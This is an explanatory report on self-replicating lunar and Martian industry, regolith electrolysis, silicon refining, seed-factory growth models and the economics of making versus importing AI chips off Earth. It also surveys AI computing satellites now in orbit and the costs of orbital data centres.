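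Neither paper checks its elements against the needs of a modern chip fab, and Ellery's design does not use one. *Provisioning the Naked Astronaut with Bounty on Mars using Robotic Self-Replicators* (Ellery and Muscatello, 2020) applies the same approach to Mars. It replaces transistors with vacuum tubes, the glass valves used in 1940s computers, because a factory could make them from nickel, steel, tungsten and glass. It also assumes that Martian copper will be hard to reach, so it uses nickel or an iron-nickel-cobalt alloy for wiring. Nickel conducts electricity only 40% as well as aluminium.

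Vacuum tubes could control simple machines but could not run AI. ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes and drew 150 kilowatts. At that rate, a machine with as many tubes as Nvidia's B200 has transistors (208 billion) would draw about 1.7 trillion watts, roughly half of the world's average electricity use. This is a problem for Ellery's scheme, because his 2025 paper holds that a self-copying machine needs capable AI. Operators on Earth could steer such machines on the Moon by radio, but on Mars the AI would have to run on chips. Earth would therefore keep its leverage over AI compute even with full closure in Ellery's sense.

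### Splitting regolith with electricity

Most ways of getting oxygen and metal out of rock need an added chemical. Hot hydrogen pulls oxygen out of iron minerals and forms water, which an electric current can split. Carbon works similarly at higher temperatures. Both are rare on the Moon, so a plant would have to recover nearly all of its supply from every batch.

Molten regolith electrolysis needs only heat and electricity. In the reactor that Blue Origin is developing, called Blue Alchemist, the steps are as follows:

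1. A heater melts crushed regolith at about 1,600 °C. The melt conducts electricity because its atoms carry charges and can move.
2. Two electrodes pass a current through the melt. Positive ions of metal and silicon drift to the negative electrode, pick up electrons and collect there as liquid. Negative oxygen ions drift to the other electrode, give up electrons and bubble off as gas.
3. Operators raise the voltage in stages. Iron gives up its oxygen most easily, then silicon, then aluminium, so they can draw off each in turn.
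4. The remaining melt cools into glass or solid bricks.

For pure oxides at this temperature, the voltages are about 0.8 volts for iron, 1.5 for silicon and 1.9 for aluminium. The separation is imperfect because regolith is a mixture and these voltages are close together. Ellery and Muscatello cite earlier studies that produced iron along with an iron-silicon alloy. Titanium and boron separate from oxygen at nearly the same voltage as silicon, so some of each would probably come out with it. The silicon therefore needs refining after it leaves the reactor.

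The melt also corrodes almost any container. One remedy is to let a layer of regolith freeze against the wall, so the melt touches only solid regolith. The oxygen electrode has no such protection, and an ordinary graphite one would burn. Laboratory cells have used iridium, one of the rarest metals in Earth's crust. A settlement using iridium electrodes would need replacements or a way to recover the worn metal, unless it developed a substitute it could make locally.

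### Oxygen, metals and solar cells

The oxygen tests are the most advanced. In 2008 and 2010, NASA engineers and their partners tested hydrogen and carbon systems for extracting oxygen on the volcanic slopes of Mauna Kea in Hawaii. In 2023, a team at NASA's Johnson Space Center used a laser to melt simulated soil in a vacuum chamber in the presence of carbon. Instruments detected carbon monoxide, which shows that the carbon had taken oxygen from the melt.

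Researchers at the University of Glasgow, supported by the European Space Agency, tested a different method. They placed powdered simulant in molten calcium chloride at 950 °C and ran a current through it. After 50 hours they had removed 96% of the oxygen, leaving a powder of mixed metal alloys. However, they detected only about a third of the oxygen as gas, and the rest had corroded the reactor. The salt contains chlorine, which a lunar plant would have to import or carefully reuse.

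NASA has also made oxygen on Mars itself. MOXIE, a toaster-sized device on the Perseverance rover, heated Martian air to about 800 °C and used an electric current to pull oxygen ions out of the carbon dioxide through a ceramic membrane. It ran 16 times between 2021 and 2023 and made 122 grams of oxygen in total, enough for one astronaut to breathe for about three and a half hours. It produced up to 12 grams an hour at a purity of at least 98%. MOXIE worked day and night and in different seasons, which is good evidence that the chemistry is reliable. But it only had to process air, which is far simpler than digging, melting and separating rock.

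Blue Origin aims to go furthest towards electronics. The company reports in *Blue Alchemist Technology Powers Our Lunar Future* (2023) that it has made solar cells and aluminium wire from simulant since 2021 and has demonstrated every step. The cells need a glass cover because radiation would otherwise ruin them within days, or "a few tens of days" according to Marks. The company expects cells with a cover made from the reactor's leftovers to last more than ten years. It has not said how efficient or large the cells are, or how many it has made.

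According to Blue Origin's *Blue Alchemist Hits Major Milestone Toward Permanent and Sustainable Lunar Infrastructure* (2025), the system passed its critical design review in September 2025. Such a review judges whether a design is ready to build and does not test the finished system. The next step, planned for 2026, was a complete run in large vacuum chambers. Vlada Stamenkovic, who leads the work, told Marks that the system would turn regolith simulant into a solar cell without anyone touching it. NASA has contributed $34.7 million.

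In April 2026 Blue Origin also presented Air Pioneer, a small reactor that extracts oxygen and, according to the company, yields iron, aluminium, silicon and glass. Antena 3's *Compania Blue Origin a lui Jeff Bezos a reușit să separe oxigenul*, relaying a report in The Telegraph, calls it a world first. It may be the first reactor of its kind small enough to fly, but researchers at the Johnson Space Center had already extracted oxygen from real Apollo soil in the 1990s by heating it in hydrogen. Blue Origin also received a small Apollo sample and, according to Antena 3, used it to design an accurate simulant.

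Making solar cells on site would be a major step towards energy independence. Blue Origin wants each settlement to generate at least one megawatt from locally made panels. That is nearly seven times the output of the space station's arrays, but less than a hundredth of the power a leading chip fab uses. SpaceX's plan for lunar satellite factories also depends on making solar panels from regolith, and in models of a self-expanding lunar industry, the first generation of machines makes similar products.

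### How pure is the silicon?

Blue Origin says that its silicon is more than 99.999% pure. That allows up to 10,000 foreign atoms per billion.

| Silicon | Purity | Foreign atoms per billion |
|---|---|---|
| From an ordinary smelter on Earth | About 99% | About 10,000,000 |
| Blue Alchemist, from simulant (company's claim) | Over 99.999% | Under 10,000 |
| For solar cells on Earth | 99.9999% to 99.9999999% | 1,000 to 1 |
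| For processors | At least 99.9999999% | 1 or less |

By this measure, the company has achieved three of the seven tenfold reductions in impurities needed to turn smelter silicon into processor silicon. The claim comes without an independent analysis or a list of the remaining impurities, and which ones remain matters as much as their total amount. Iron and titanium are both abundant in regolith. Iron harms an ordinary silicon cell at a few parts per billion, and titanium at well under one. Blue Origin deposits its silicon in thin layers, which tolerate more impurities than a thick wafer because the charges have less distance to travel.

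Removing the metals should be the easier part. When molten silicon freezes slowly, only about one iron atom in 100,000 enters the crystal, and the rest stay in the liquid. Blue Origin says its refining uses only sunlight and the silicon from its reactor, so it may well use this effect. Phosphorus is harder to remove by freezing, but it evaporates from molten silicon in a vacuum, which the Moon has naturally.

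Boron is hard to remove this way because about 80% of it freezes into the crystal and it barely evaporates. The hydrogen chloride distillation used on Earth removes it, but that process needs chlorine and hydrogen, which Blue Origin's method is meant to avoid. Both are available on Mars, so conventional refining would probably be easier there. Processor wafers usually contain some boron on purpose, at around 20 atoms per billion, so a lunar refinery would only have to reduce it to a known, even level.

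### Which spare parts a printer can make

A settlement with metal could print some of its spare parts. Most metal printers spread a thin layer of powder, melt a pattern into it with a laser or an electron beam, and repeat. Electron beams need a vacuum, which the Moon's surface already has, so an electron-beam printer there could do without much of the pumping equipment.

Printers in orbit have made small objects from plastic and steel brought from Earth. In December 2014 NASA sent the design of a ratchet wrench to the space station, where a plastic printer from the American firm Made In Space produced it in about four hours. A metal printer that Airbus built for ESA was launched in January 2024 and finished its first complete part that summer. It melts stainless-steel wire with a laser and takes about 40 hours to make each object, which can be up to 9 cm high and 5 cm wide.

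Printing with regolith itself has produced cruder results. Ellery and Muscatello describe a test in which a 50-watt laser fused simulant into ceramic bricks. Pores made up 40% of the bricks' volume, which is far too porous for machine parts, though acceptable for walls. Metal from a regolith reactor would have to be made into powder or wire of a consistent alloy before it could be printed, and the Glasgow process left a mixture of alloys.

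With good metal, a printer could make brackets, ducts, pipe fittings, housings, hand tools and moulds for casting larger pieces. These account for much of the mass of a settlement's equipment, so printing them would raise closure considerably. It would reduce Earth's leverage less, because a pump with a printed housing still stops when its imported bearing fails.

Printed metal is too rough for good ball bearings without further finishing. Ellery and Muscatello put the surface roughness of metal parts from laser and electron-beam printers at 30 to 50 thousandths of a millimetre. The tracks in a good ball bearing have to be hundreds of times smoother. A workshop could print a rough ring and then grind it, but it would need grinding machines, hard abrasives and instruments that measure to a fraction of a thousandth of a millimetre.

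Making seals is mainly a chemistry problem. Ellery and Muscatello outline a way to make silicone rubber from carbon dioxide, hydrogen, hydrogen chloride and silicon, which would suit many doors, pipes and cables. But the plasma in an etching machine destroys ordinary rubber, so chipmakers use seals rich in fluorine. These seals are light enough to stockpile, but a settlement that ran out would have to build a fluorine industry to make more.

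A printer cannot make most sensors or any useful control electronics. Ellery and Muscatello propose using quartz crystals in fairly simple sensors that measure pressure and force, but growing the quartz takes 40 to 80 days at 350 °C and about 1,500 times Earth's atmospheric pressure. Other sensors contain chips, as does the controller of nearly every modern motor, pump and valve. Printed transistors exist on Earth, but they are far too large and slow to replace those chips.

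Ellery and Muscatello regard printed motors and printed electronics as the key to any machine that copies itself, and they report progress on the motors. A motor needs iron for its frame, silicon steel for its magnetic core, wire for its coils, and insulation between the coils, all of which a settlement could eventually make. Printing the electronics is still a hypothesis in their paper. They also reject the usual compromise of importing such parts, which engineers call "vitamins", because a machine that depends on them does not fully copy itself.

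### What nobody has tried on the Moon

No one has reported running the full process from regolith to metal or solar cell on the Moon. The reactors have worked under Earth's gravity, mostly on simulant. In weaker gravity, oxygen bubbles rise more slowly and can cling to the electrode, where they block the current. Blue Origin has studied this in computer simulations of different reactor and electrode shapes. Marks quotes Stamenkovic as expecting lunar regolith to be "full of surprises".

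Simulants reproduce the minerals in real regolith well, but they don't fully reproduce its glassy clumps welded together by tiny meteorites, its specks of metallic iron or its gases from the solar wind. Regolith dust would also wear down excavators, and a reactor test in a vacuum chamber does not address this unless the excavators are in the chamber too.

Long operation may be the hardest condition to reproduce in tests. A solar-powered reactor would lose power during the two-week lunar night, when the ground cools to −133 °C or below, and the melt would freeze around the electrodes unless the settlement had stored energy or nuclear power. Even the sunniest spots near the poles have some dark periods. Chip-grade refining also has to stay clean throughout, because one contaminated batch can spoil equipment as well as silicon. The longest published regolith runs have lasted hours or days.

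## Models of an industry that builds itself on the Moon

Engineers have tried to calculate whether a settlement's machines could go on building one another for decades, which a reactor that melts simulant for a few hours cannot show. They start with a small set of machines landed on the Moon, work out how fast it could make more machines from regolith, and follow the growth until the industry needs little or nothing from Earth. These calculations link mining, refining, manufacturing and assembly, which no experiment has yet done. They are weakest on chip-making, the step that matters most for compute.

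### The seed factory of 1980

After the Second World War, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. He imagined it in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine picks out a part, checks it against instructions on a tape and joins it to the previous one. When the copy is complete, it also copies the tape. A factory on the Moon would have to make its own parts, which von Neumann's machine finds ready-made, as Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) point out in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*.

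Their book reports a NASA study from the summer of 1980 in which one team designed such a factory. Rockets would land a 100-tonne "seed", which robots would unpack into a disc 120 metres across. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe mining robots that dig regolith around the edge of the disc and a chemical plant that separates it into useful elements. A second plant casts and cuts parts, a third assembles them, and a roof of solar cells supplies about 1.7 megawatts. After a year of setting up, the seed makes its own mass in equipment each year.

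If each seed then built one copy a year, there would be 512 seeds ten years after landing, making 51,200 tonnes a year. Freitas and Zachary prefer a case in which all the existing machines work together on the next seed. That change alone raises output after ten years to about a million tonnes a year.

The 100 tonnes was a trial value, roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Earlier estimates were 15 to 107 tonnes for simpler factories and 433 tonnes for one that could travel to another star. Freitas and Zachary call their figures for the seed's components crude estimates.

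More rigorous models of closure begin with the list of parts. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, the machines that make them add 500 new kinds, the machines that make those add 250 more, and so on. Each kind then adds half a new kind on average, and the list stops growing at 2,000. At an average of 0.9, it would stop at 10,000. At one or more, it would never stop, and the factory could not copy itself at any size. Nobody has measured this average for a real industry, but chip-making must raise it sharply, since a single EUV machine has about 100,000 parts.

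Freitas and Zachary also ask whether the factory can make enough of each part, and fast enough. For raw materials, they compare how much of an element the product needs with how much the regolith yields. If a machine is 1% copper and the regolith contains 10 parts of copper per million, the factory has to process 1,000 kilograms of regolith for each kilogram of machine, even with perfect extraction. If it processes only 10 kilograms, it gets 1% of the copper it needs. Its closure by mass could still be 99%, but it would have almost no copper wire for the machine's motors.

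Accounts differ on how close the 1980 design came to full closure. The team aimed for a factory that could build everything it contained, including electronics. Freitas and Zachary mention earlier studies of space factories that reached 90 to 96% closure, with Earth supplying "vitamin parts" such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. In *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, Metzger (2016) describes the 1980 factory as only 80% closed, so a fifth of each copy would come from Earth. He adds that a fully closed factory would need more kinds of machines and would weigh more.

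The study did include a microelectronics plant, which an appendix puts at about 7 tonnes and perhaps 20 kilowatts. That was optimistic even in 1980, when a leading processor had tens of thousands of transistors. Today one of ASML's newest EUV machines weighs 150 tonnes, more than the entire seed.

### Seven sets of machines

Metzger and colleagues tried to avoid landing 100 tonnes at once. Their first set of machines cannot copy itself but builds a cruder set, which they compare to the machinery of the 1700s. Each later set is more capable than the one before, until the industry on the Moon catches up with Earth's.

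The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes. It has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a two-tonne power station. The set runs on 64 kilowatts and turns 20 kilograms of regolith an hour into about 4 kilograms of parts. Electronics make up about 390 kilograms, or 5%, of its mass.

Metzger and colleagues put these figures into a spreadsheet that tracks mass, energy and building time from one generation to the next. They cautiously assume that most machines are retired when their successors are complete. In the model, the robots gradually learn to work without operators on Earth.

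| Generation | Mass of a machine compared with the first set | Share of electronics made on the Moon | What Earth still sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | None | Complete machines |
| 2.0 | 2.5 times | None | Boxes of electronics |
| 2.5 | 2.5 times | Only crude components | Boxes of electronics |
| 3.0 | 1.5 times | 90% | Chips, and the robots' cameras, motors and sensors |
| 4.0 | 1 | 95% | Chips, including those for the first lithography machines |
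| 5.0 | 1 | 99% | The last 1% of electronics |
| 6.0 | 1 | 100% | Nothing |

The early machines are heavier because only poor alloys are available to build them. A new generation follows every two years, which would complete the sequence in 12 to 14 years, though the paper's summary allows about 20.

The model has two main cases. If the printers run as fast as possible, Earth lands 41 tonnes in all, and the industry ends up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. If they run at half that rate, Earth lands only 12 tonnes, but the industry has just 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. Halving the speed makes the result more than 250 times smaller, because the loss compounds with every generation. (Metzger's later paper gives 100,000 tonnes for the larger case, possibly through a mix-up with the number of robots.)

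### Chip-making as an assumption

Metzger and colleagues chose the shares of locally made electronics in the table (90, 95, 99 and 100%) as targets, and their spreadsheet calculated what would follow if the industry met them. It did not calculate whether an industry making 95% of its electronics locally could build the machines for the next step, how many kinds of part those machines would need, or how many of the chips would work. They write that if the industry misses a target, it can grow more slowly to keep launches affordable.

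The model does reserve some materials for chip-making. The third generation builds 80 tonnes of construction equipment, which the fourth uses to build dust-free laboratories reinforced with 10 tonnes of metal. But the paper gives detailed masses only for the first generation, which contains no chip-making machines, so it has no figures to compare with a lithography machine from ASML or a process line at TSMC.

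Two comparisons suggest that the chips in the model must be very simple. In the smaller case, the whole industry weighs 156 tonnes at the end, about the same as one of ASML's newest machines. In the larger case, the industry uses around 10¹⁵ joules a year, an average of about 32 megawatts, when it starts making its own chips. A fab like TSMC's in Arizona alone draws more than three times as much power.

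Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar chips to have far fewer transistors than chips from Earth, but to be good enough for robots and factory controls. They expect the best lithography to come in later generations, which they did not model. Full closure in this model therefore means an industry that can keep its own machines running. Such an industry could stop importing controllers and still depend on Earth for every AI processor.

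### Printers, sunlight and robots

The time a set of machines takes to make its successor depends on its mass divided by the speed of its printers, and the model's results are very sensitive to that ratio. When Metzger and colleagues wrote, commercial printers produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of metal or plastic parts an hour. At that speed, each generation might take ten years and the whole sequence about sixty. The main cases assume 0.5 kilograms an hour.

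Adding printers helps only up to a point, because each generation must also make the extra printers for the next. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70% of the time needs about six months to print its own mass. The paper says three months, which fits its smaller printer better. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in aluminium or iron, which they think should reach 1 kilogram an hour. That seems reasonable for frames and housings, but casting doesn't help make electronics.

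Sunlight has nearly as large an effect. On a high ridge near one of the poles, solar panels might power the factory 70% of the time, compared with 40% closer to the equator. At 40%, the final industry is less than a tenth the size. A working industry would probably need one of a few sunny polar sites, or nuclear power.

The mass landed from Earth also depends on how fast the robots work. If they take three times as long to assemble a machine, the early generations need more of them and the landed mass rises to about 83 tonnes, while robots three times as fast reduce it to about 12 tonnes. Operators could use slow robots without raising the launch mass if they were willing to wait another six to eight years.

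Varying the inputs this widely helps show which ones matter. Metzger and colleagues conclude that the plan works over a broad range of values, which is true of printer speed, sunlight and assembly time. They also report that launches from Earth keep growing if the Moon never makes chips, but they did not vary the effort that chip-making would take.

In his 2016 paper, Metzger calls the modelling "simplistic" and says its purpose was to motivate a larger study that nobody had funded. He estimates that the landed hardware would cost $17 billion to $60 billion if it cost as much per tonne as the International Space Station. He also doubts that the machines could operate without people nearby, since some will break in ways that robots cannot fix. He expects the programme to take two to four decades with a crewed outpost to repair them.

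### Ellery's way round the chip

Ellery takes the opposite approach to Metzger and colleagues, arguing in *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016) that a self-copying factory needs close to 100% closure because it has to make all of its components and the tools that make them. The simplest way to reduce what the factory must make is to use fewer kinds of component, so his designs replace transistors with vacuum tubes.

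Ellery and Muscatello try to use each component for several jobs. Vacuum tubes amplify signals, and similar devices turn concentrated sunlight into electricity and produce the electron beam for a metal printer. Motors drive the machines and can also store energy in flywheels. The design leaves out printers that use lasers, because lasers are hard to make, and aluminium, because iron alloys can replace it in most uses. These choices are a sensible response to the growing list of parts that worried Freitas and Zachary.

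The laboratory work is much less advanced than the design. By 2020 the team had printed a motor's rotor from plastic filled with iron particles and had printed flat patterns to replace its wire coils. The team had also printed the fixed magnets, but these still used ordinary wire, and people assembled much of the motor by hand. Ellery and Muscatello wrote that they had "almost achieved" a fully printed motor. Ellery still describes self-copying machines as a near-term capability in his 2025 paper.

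The proposed seed for Mars weighs 10 tonnes. A 2024 conference abstract, *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, gives the same figure for the Moon, but has the seed grow to 100 tonnes before it starts to copy itself. The 1980 estimate was also 100 tonnes, and the smaller case in Metzger and colleagues' model stays near that mass for several generations. They think the agreement might be significant, but it is weak evidence because the 1980 figure was a trial value and none of the three estimates includes a fab for advanced chips.

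*Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing*, a recent proposal on the Space Settlement Progress blog, describes a lunar industry that makes its own frames, panels, wires, mirrors and some battery parts. It imports seals, spares, precision inserts for motors and sensors, and the first rovers' electronics from Earth. The goal is for imports to grow more slowly than the settlement, rather than to end them.

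### Why imports grow as fast as the industry

Let M(t) be the mass of new equipment that an industry builds in year t, and let f be the imported fraction, the share of that mass that has to come from Earth. Imports in that year are then

f × M(t)

If f stays constant, imports double whenever the industry doubles. The table shows an industry that builds 100 tonnes of equipment in its first year and doubles its output every year after that.

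| Year | New equipment | Imports at f = 20% | Imports at f = 1% | Imports at f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 t | 20 t | 1 t | 10 kg |
| 11 | 102,400 t | 20,480 t | 1,024 t | 10 t |
| 21 | 105 million t | 21 million t | 1 million t | 10,500 t |

The 20% column corresponds to Metzger's reading of the 1980 factory. At that rate the industry needs more than a hundred 150-tonne deliveries in year 11, and no foreseeable fleet could supply it in year 21.

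Lowering the imported fraction delays the growth in imports, but only a fraction of zero ends it. The number of doublings by which a given level of imports is delayed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the old fraction to the new one. In this example, going from 20% to 1% delays it by a little over four years, and going from 1% to 0.01% delays it by nearly seven more.

The targets that Metzger and colleagues set for electronics can be converted into imported fractions. If electronics stay at 5% of an industry's mass, making 90% of them locally leaves f at 0.5%, making 95% leaves 0.25%, and making 99% leaves 0.05%. Bare chips weigh much less than the boards and boxes around them. At f = 0.01%, each tonne of machinery contains 100 grams of chips, about as much silicon as 70 large processors, which is probably more than excavators and printers need.

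Metzger and colleagues conclude from this kind of growth that "tiny computer chips alone become too expensive to launch within a few decades". That would happen within a few decades only if the industry kept growing exponentially throughout. Their conclusion also leaves out the industry's revenue. If f is constant, the cost of imports per tonne of new equipment stays constant too, or falls as rockets get cheaper, so an industry that sells satellites or computing could pay for its chips however large it grew. Growing imports are a problem mainly for their plan, in which Earth stops investing after a few decades and receives the benefits free.

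### What the chips weigh

A large processor die, the piece of silicon before packaging, covers about 800 square millimetres and is 0.775 mm thick. At the density of silicon, it weighs about 1.4 grams, so a million weigh 1.4 tonnes.

An AI processor needs more than one die. Nvidia's B200 has two, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them. Each stack is about 11 mm square and 0.7 mm high and should weigh about 0.2 grams, which brings the silicon in a B200 to roughly 5 grams. The package's base and metal parts bring the total to perhaps 100 grams, though Nvidia does not publish that figure. Nvidia lists its eight-processor DGX B200 server at 142 kilograms, or about 18 kilograms per processor.

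The price of delivery is even less certain. Space Settlement Progress' *A vision for industry on the Moon* reports a current cost of around a million dollars per kilogram. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one kilogram near the lunar poles requires launching four into low orbit, and they expected a launch price of $1,500 to $2,400 per kilogram. Launch would then cost $6,000 to $9,600 per kilogram landed, excluding the lander, so $10,000 is a reasonable optimistic estimate for the future.

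| What Earth sends for a million B200s | Mass | Freight at $1 million per kg | Freight at $10,000 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon only | 5 t | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Packaged processors | 100 t | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Complete servers | 18,000 t | $18 trillion | $180 billion |

In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a processor of this generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000, so a million would cost $30 billion to $40 billion. Even at today's freight prices, sending the bare silicon would add only about 15% to that, while sending complete servers would cost hundreds of times the price of the processors. A lunar industry would save a great deal by making racks, cooling systems, cables and power supplies, as SpaceX intends to do with its satellites. It would save less by packaging the chips, and hardly anything by making the silicon.

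Making processors on the Moon can even increase freight if the wafers are imported. The 33,000 or more blank wafers needed for a million B200s would weigh 4.3 tonnes. The finished dies cut from them weigh 2.9 tonnes, because the wafer edges are wasted and fabrication adds almost no mass. A lunar fab would therefore save no freight on processors until the settlement could also make its own wafers, and it would still have to import any resists, gases and spare parts it could not make.

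### When a lunar fab would pay

No company appears to have published the mass of a fab, so it is harder to estimate than the mass of its chips. A minimal line might have one EUV machine of 180 tonnes and a hundred other machines that average 10 tonnes each, for a total of about 1,200 tonnes. This excludes the building, the power supply, the water plant and a plant for memory. The purchase price can be estimated at $20 billion, half of the $40 billion estimate for TSMC's first two Arizona fabs.

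From these figures, one can calculate the number of B200s whose freight would cost as much as buying and landing the fab.

| Delivery price per kg | Fab, bought and landed | Break-even if only silicon travels | Break-even if packaged processors travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1.2 trillion | 240 million B200s | 12 million B200s |
| $10,000 | $32 billion | 640 million B200s | 32 million B200s |
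| $100 | $20 billion | 40 billion B200s | 2 billion B200s |

Each B200 draws up to a kilowatt, so the lowest break-even point in the table, 12 million B200s, would need up to 12 gigawatts. SpaceX, one of the biggest AI developers, aims to have about 13 gigawatts on Earth by the end of 2027. The 640 million in the second row would draw more electricity than the United States uses on average. The true break-even points would be higher, because these figures leave out the fab's staff, its supplies and the difficulty of running it on the Moon.

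Cheap rockets weaken the case for a lunar fab. They reduce the cost of landing the fab and the cost of shipping chips by the same proportion, but they don't change the fab's purchase price. At a freight rate of $100 a kilogram, the silicon in a B200 costs 50 cents to deliver.

The same test applies to the ordinary control chips that Metzger and colleagues mainly have in mind. If each tonne of machinery needs 100 grams of chips, an industry would have to build 12 million tonnes of equipment before its chips weighed as much as the 1,200-tonne fab. In the model's larger case, the industry makes all its own chips once it has 40,000 tonnes of equipment, which is 300 times too little by this measure. A fab for simple chips might weigh a tenth as much, but the industry would still have 30 times too little equipment.

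Exponential growth would eventually close the gap. Metzger and colleagues assume that the finished industry can triple in size every year, which would take it from 40,000 tonnes to 12 million in a little over five years. A lunar site that started with 100,000 AI chips and doubled them every year would need 32 million after about eight years and 640 million after about thirteen. Their claim that chips become too expensive to launch could therefore come true within a few decades, but only for an industry that had already grown very large on imported chips. Until then, Earth could stop the site's compute from growing by withholding new chips. As bare silicon, these would weigh about half a tonne in the first year, 64 tonnes in the eighth and 2,000 tonnes in the thirteenth.

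Besides saving on freight, a settlement might want its own fab to avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. At Nvidia's prices, about 600,000 B200s cost as much as a $20 billion fab. But a company with that motive could build the fab on Earth, near its suppliers and engineers, and fly the chips to the Moon for very little.

Fear of an embargo would be a better reason to build a fab on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues warn that the first country to control a self-expanding industry in space would keep a permanent lead in industrial power. But even as protection against an embargo, storing chips would be cheaper for many years. If 9% of a million B200s failed each year, twenty years' worth of replacements would contain 9 tonnes of silicon and weigh 180 tonnes fully packaged, as much as one EUV machine. The replacements would cost around $3 billion a year to buy, but they would work on arrival, while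 a fab on the Moon might take decades to produce anything comparable.

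## Computers already in orbit, and how long they would last without resupply

SpaceX has not built anything on the Moon yet, but several companies already run AI chips in low Earth orbit. All of those chips came from fabs on Earth. The satellites described below have a combined peak speed equal to that of about 13 Nvidia B200 processors, fewer than Nvidia puts in two ordinary servers. For now, the satellites are mainly useful for testing how well chips survive in space.

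### What runs in orbit today

Starcloud, an American startup, launched the 60-kilogram Starcloud-1 in November 2025 with one Nvidia H100, which IEEE Spectrum described as a hundred times as powerful as any computer previously flown in space. The company says it has used the satellite to train an AI model and to run one of Google's. Its next satellite, due in January 2027, should generate about 8 kilowatts, roughly a hundred times as much as the first, according to *Nvidia вложилась в Starcloud* (2026). That implies about 80 watts for Starcloud-1. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the satellite can presumably run it at full speed only in short bursts.

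China has more computing power in orbit. It launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. Nine months later they were running ten AI models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and six of the satellites had linked to one another, according to People's Daily's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026). The Chinese company ADA Space launched eight more computing satellites on 14 October 2026 and plans 2,800, of which 400 would train models, according to Global Times' *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network*.

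| Satellite | Launch | AI chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | November 2025 | One Nvidia H100 | About 80 W |
| Libra (ADA Space) | October 2026 | As fast as about seven B200s | Cooling for about 10 kW |
| Suncatcher M1 (Google) | October 2026 | Four Google TPUs | About 1 kW |
| Starmind AI1 (SpaceX) | Planned for 2027 | 72 Nvidia Rubin processors | 175 kW |

Published totals for the Chinese satellites conflict. In its own press release, Adaspace (2026) puts its whole fleet at nearly 50 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second), of which Libra supplies 32. Before Libra flew, Global Times' *Building computing power in space* gave 50 petaflops for the 12 Three-Body satellites. Reports when those satellites launched gave 5 petaflops, which fits Adaspace's total much better.

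The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, also trained a language model on Libra for 45 minutes and 33 seconds without a break, and the model's error rate fell steadily. The test shows that the chips, software and cooling can work together in orbit for that long. At its rated speed, Libra could perform about 9 × 10¹⁹ calculations in that time. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵, more than 200,000 times as many.

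Google's Project Suncatcher prototype satellite launched on 1 October 2026. Its four processors run for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat, and Google hopes to keep the satellite working for a year (WXXI News, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*, 2026). At the end of October, Beals announced the satellite's first response from an AI model (*We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, 2026).

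SpaceX's Starmind satellites would be far larger. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia unveiled their computer, Kyber Galaxy, which has 72 Rubin processors and can recover from glitches caused by charged particles. It weighs about half a tonne, excluding the solar panels and radiators. Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (2026) reports that the first should launch in 2027, though Nvidia says some of the products it described are still in development. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) adds that other companies' spacecraft may also use the system.

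Each satellite would average 175 kilowatts of computing and shed its heat through 1,700 square feet (158 square metres) of radiators, according to Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*. If the panels radiate from both sides, they would have to run at nearly 60 °C, about the hottest Forethought thinks the coolant can get before the chips overheat. The design therefore looks possible, but with little thermal margin.

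The US Federal Communications Commission has approved a million of these satellites. Lenders are warier, because they accepted Nvidia chips as collateral for $43 billion of loans to SpaceX and would struggle to repossess chips in orbit (Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs are designed for Elon Musk's orbiting AI data centers*).

### When orbit becomes cheaper than Earth

The argument for putting computers in orbit is that power is cheap there. A solar panel in near-constant sunlight produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth, and it needs almost no batteries. Forethought's cost model compares the price of building one gigawatt of AI computing and running it for five years in orbit and on Earth.

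| Where the computing runs | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, on the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, off the grid, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, off the grid, solar with batteries | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

Computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in every case, so even the cheapest orbital version costs only 18% less than the cheapest one on Earth. Solar power in orbit costs the same as off-grid solar power on Earth when the launch price is about $250 per kilogram. The whole data centre breaks even at about $100 per kilogram, because its cost also includes radiators, the satellite's structure and the chips that fail.

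Launch now costs about $1,500 per kilogram, according to Forethought, while Cybernews' *Google AI chips in space face a launch cost test* puts it at $3,600. Forethought's launch figures imply about 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt would cost about $60 billion, more than twice the cost of the hardware. The launch price would have to fall fifteenfold. Forethought expects that only if SpaceX can fly both stages of Starship about ten times each.

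*Data centers in space*, a report by the consultancy Thunder Said Energy, estimates that data centres in orbit would cost about twice as much as those on Earth and identifies space debris as the most likely obstacle. At today's launch prices, Forethought's figures also put the cost of orbit at more than twice that of Earth, so much of the disagreement between the two estimates may be about how cheap Starship will become.

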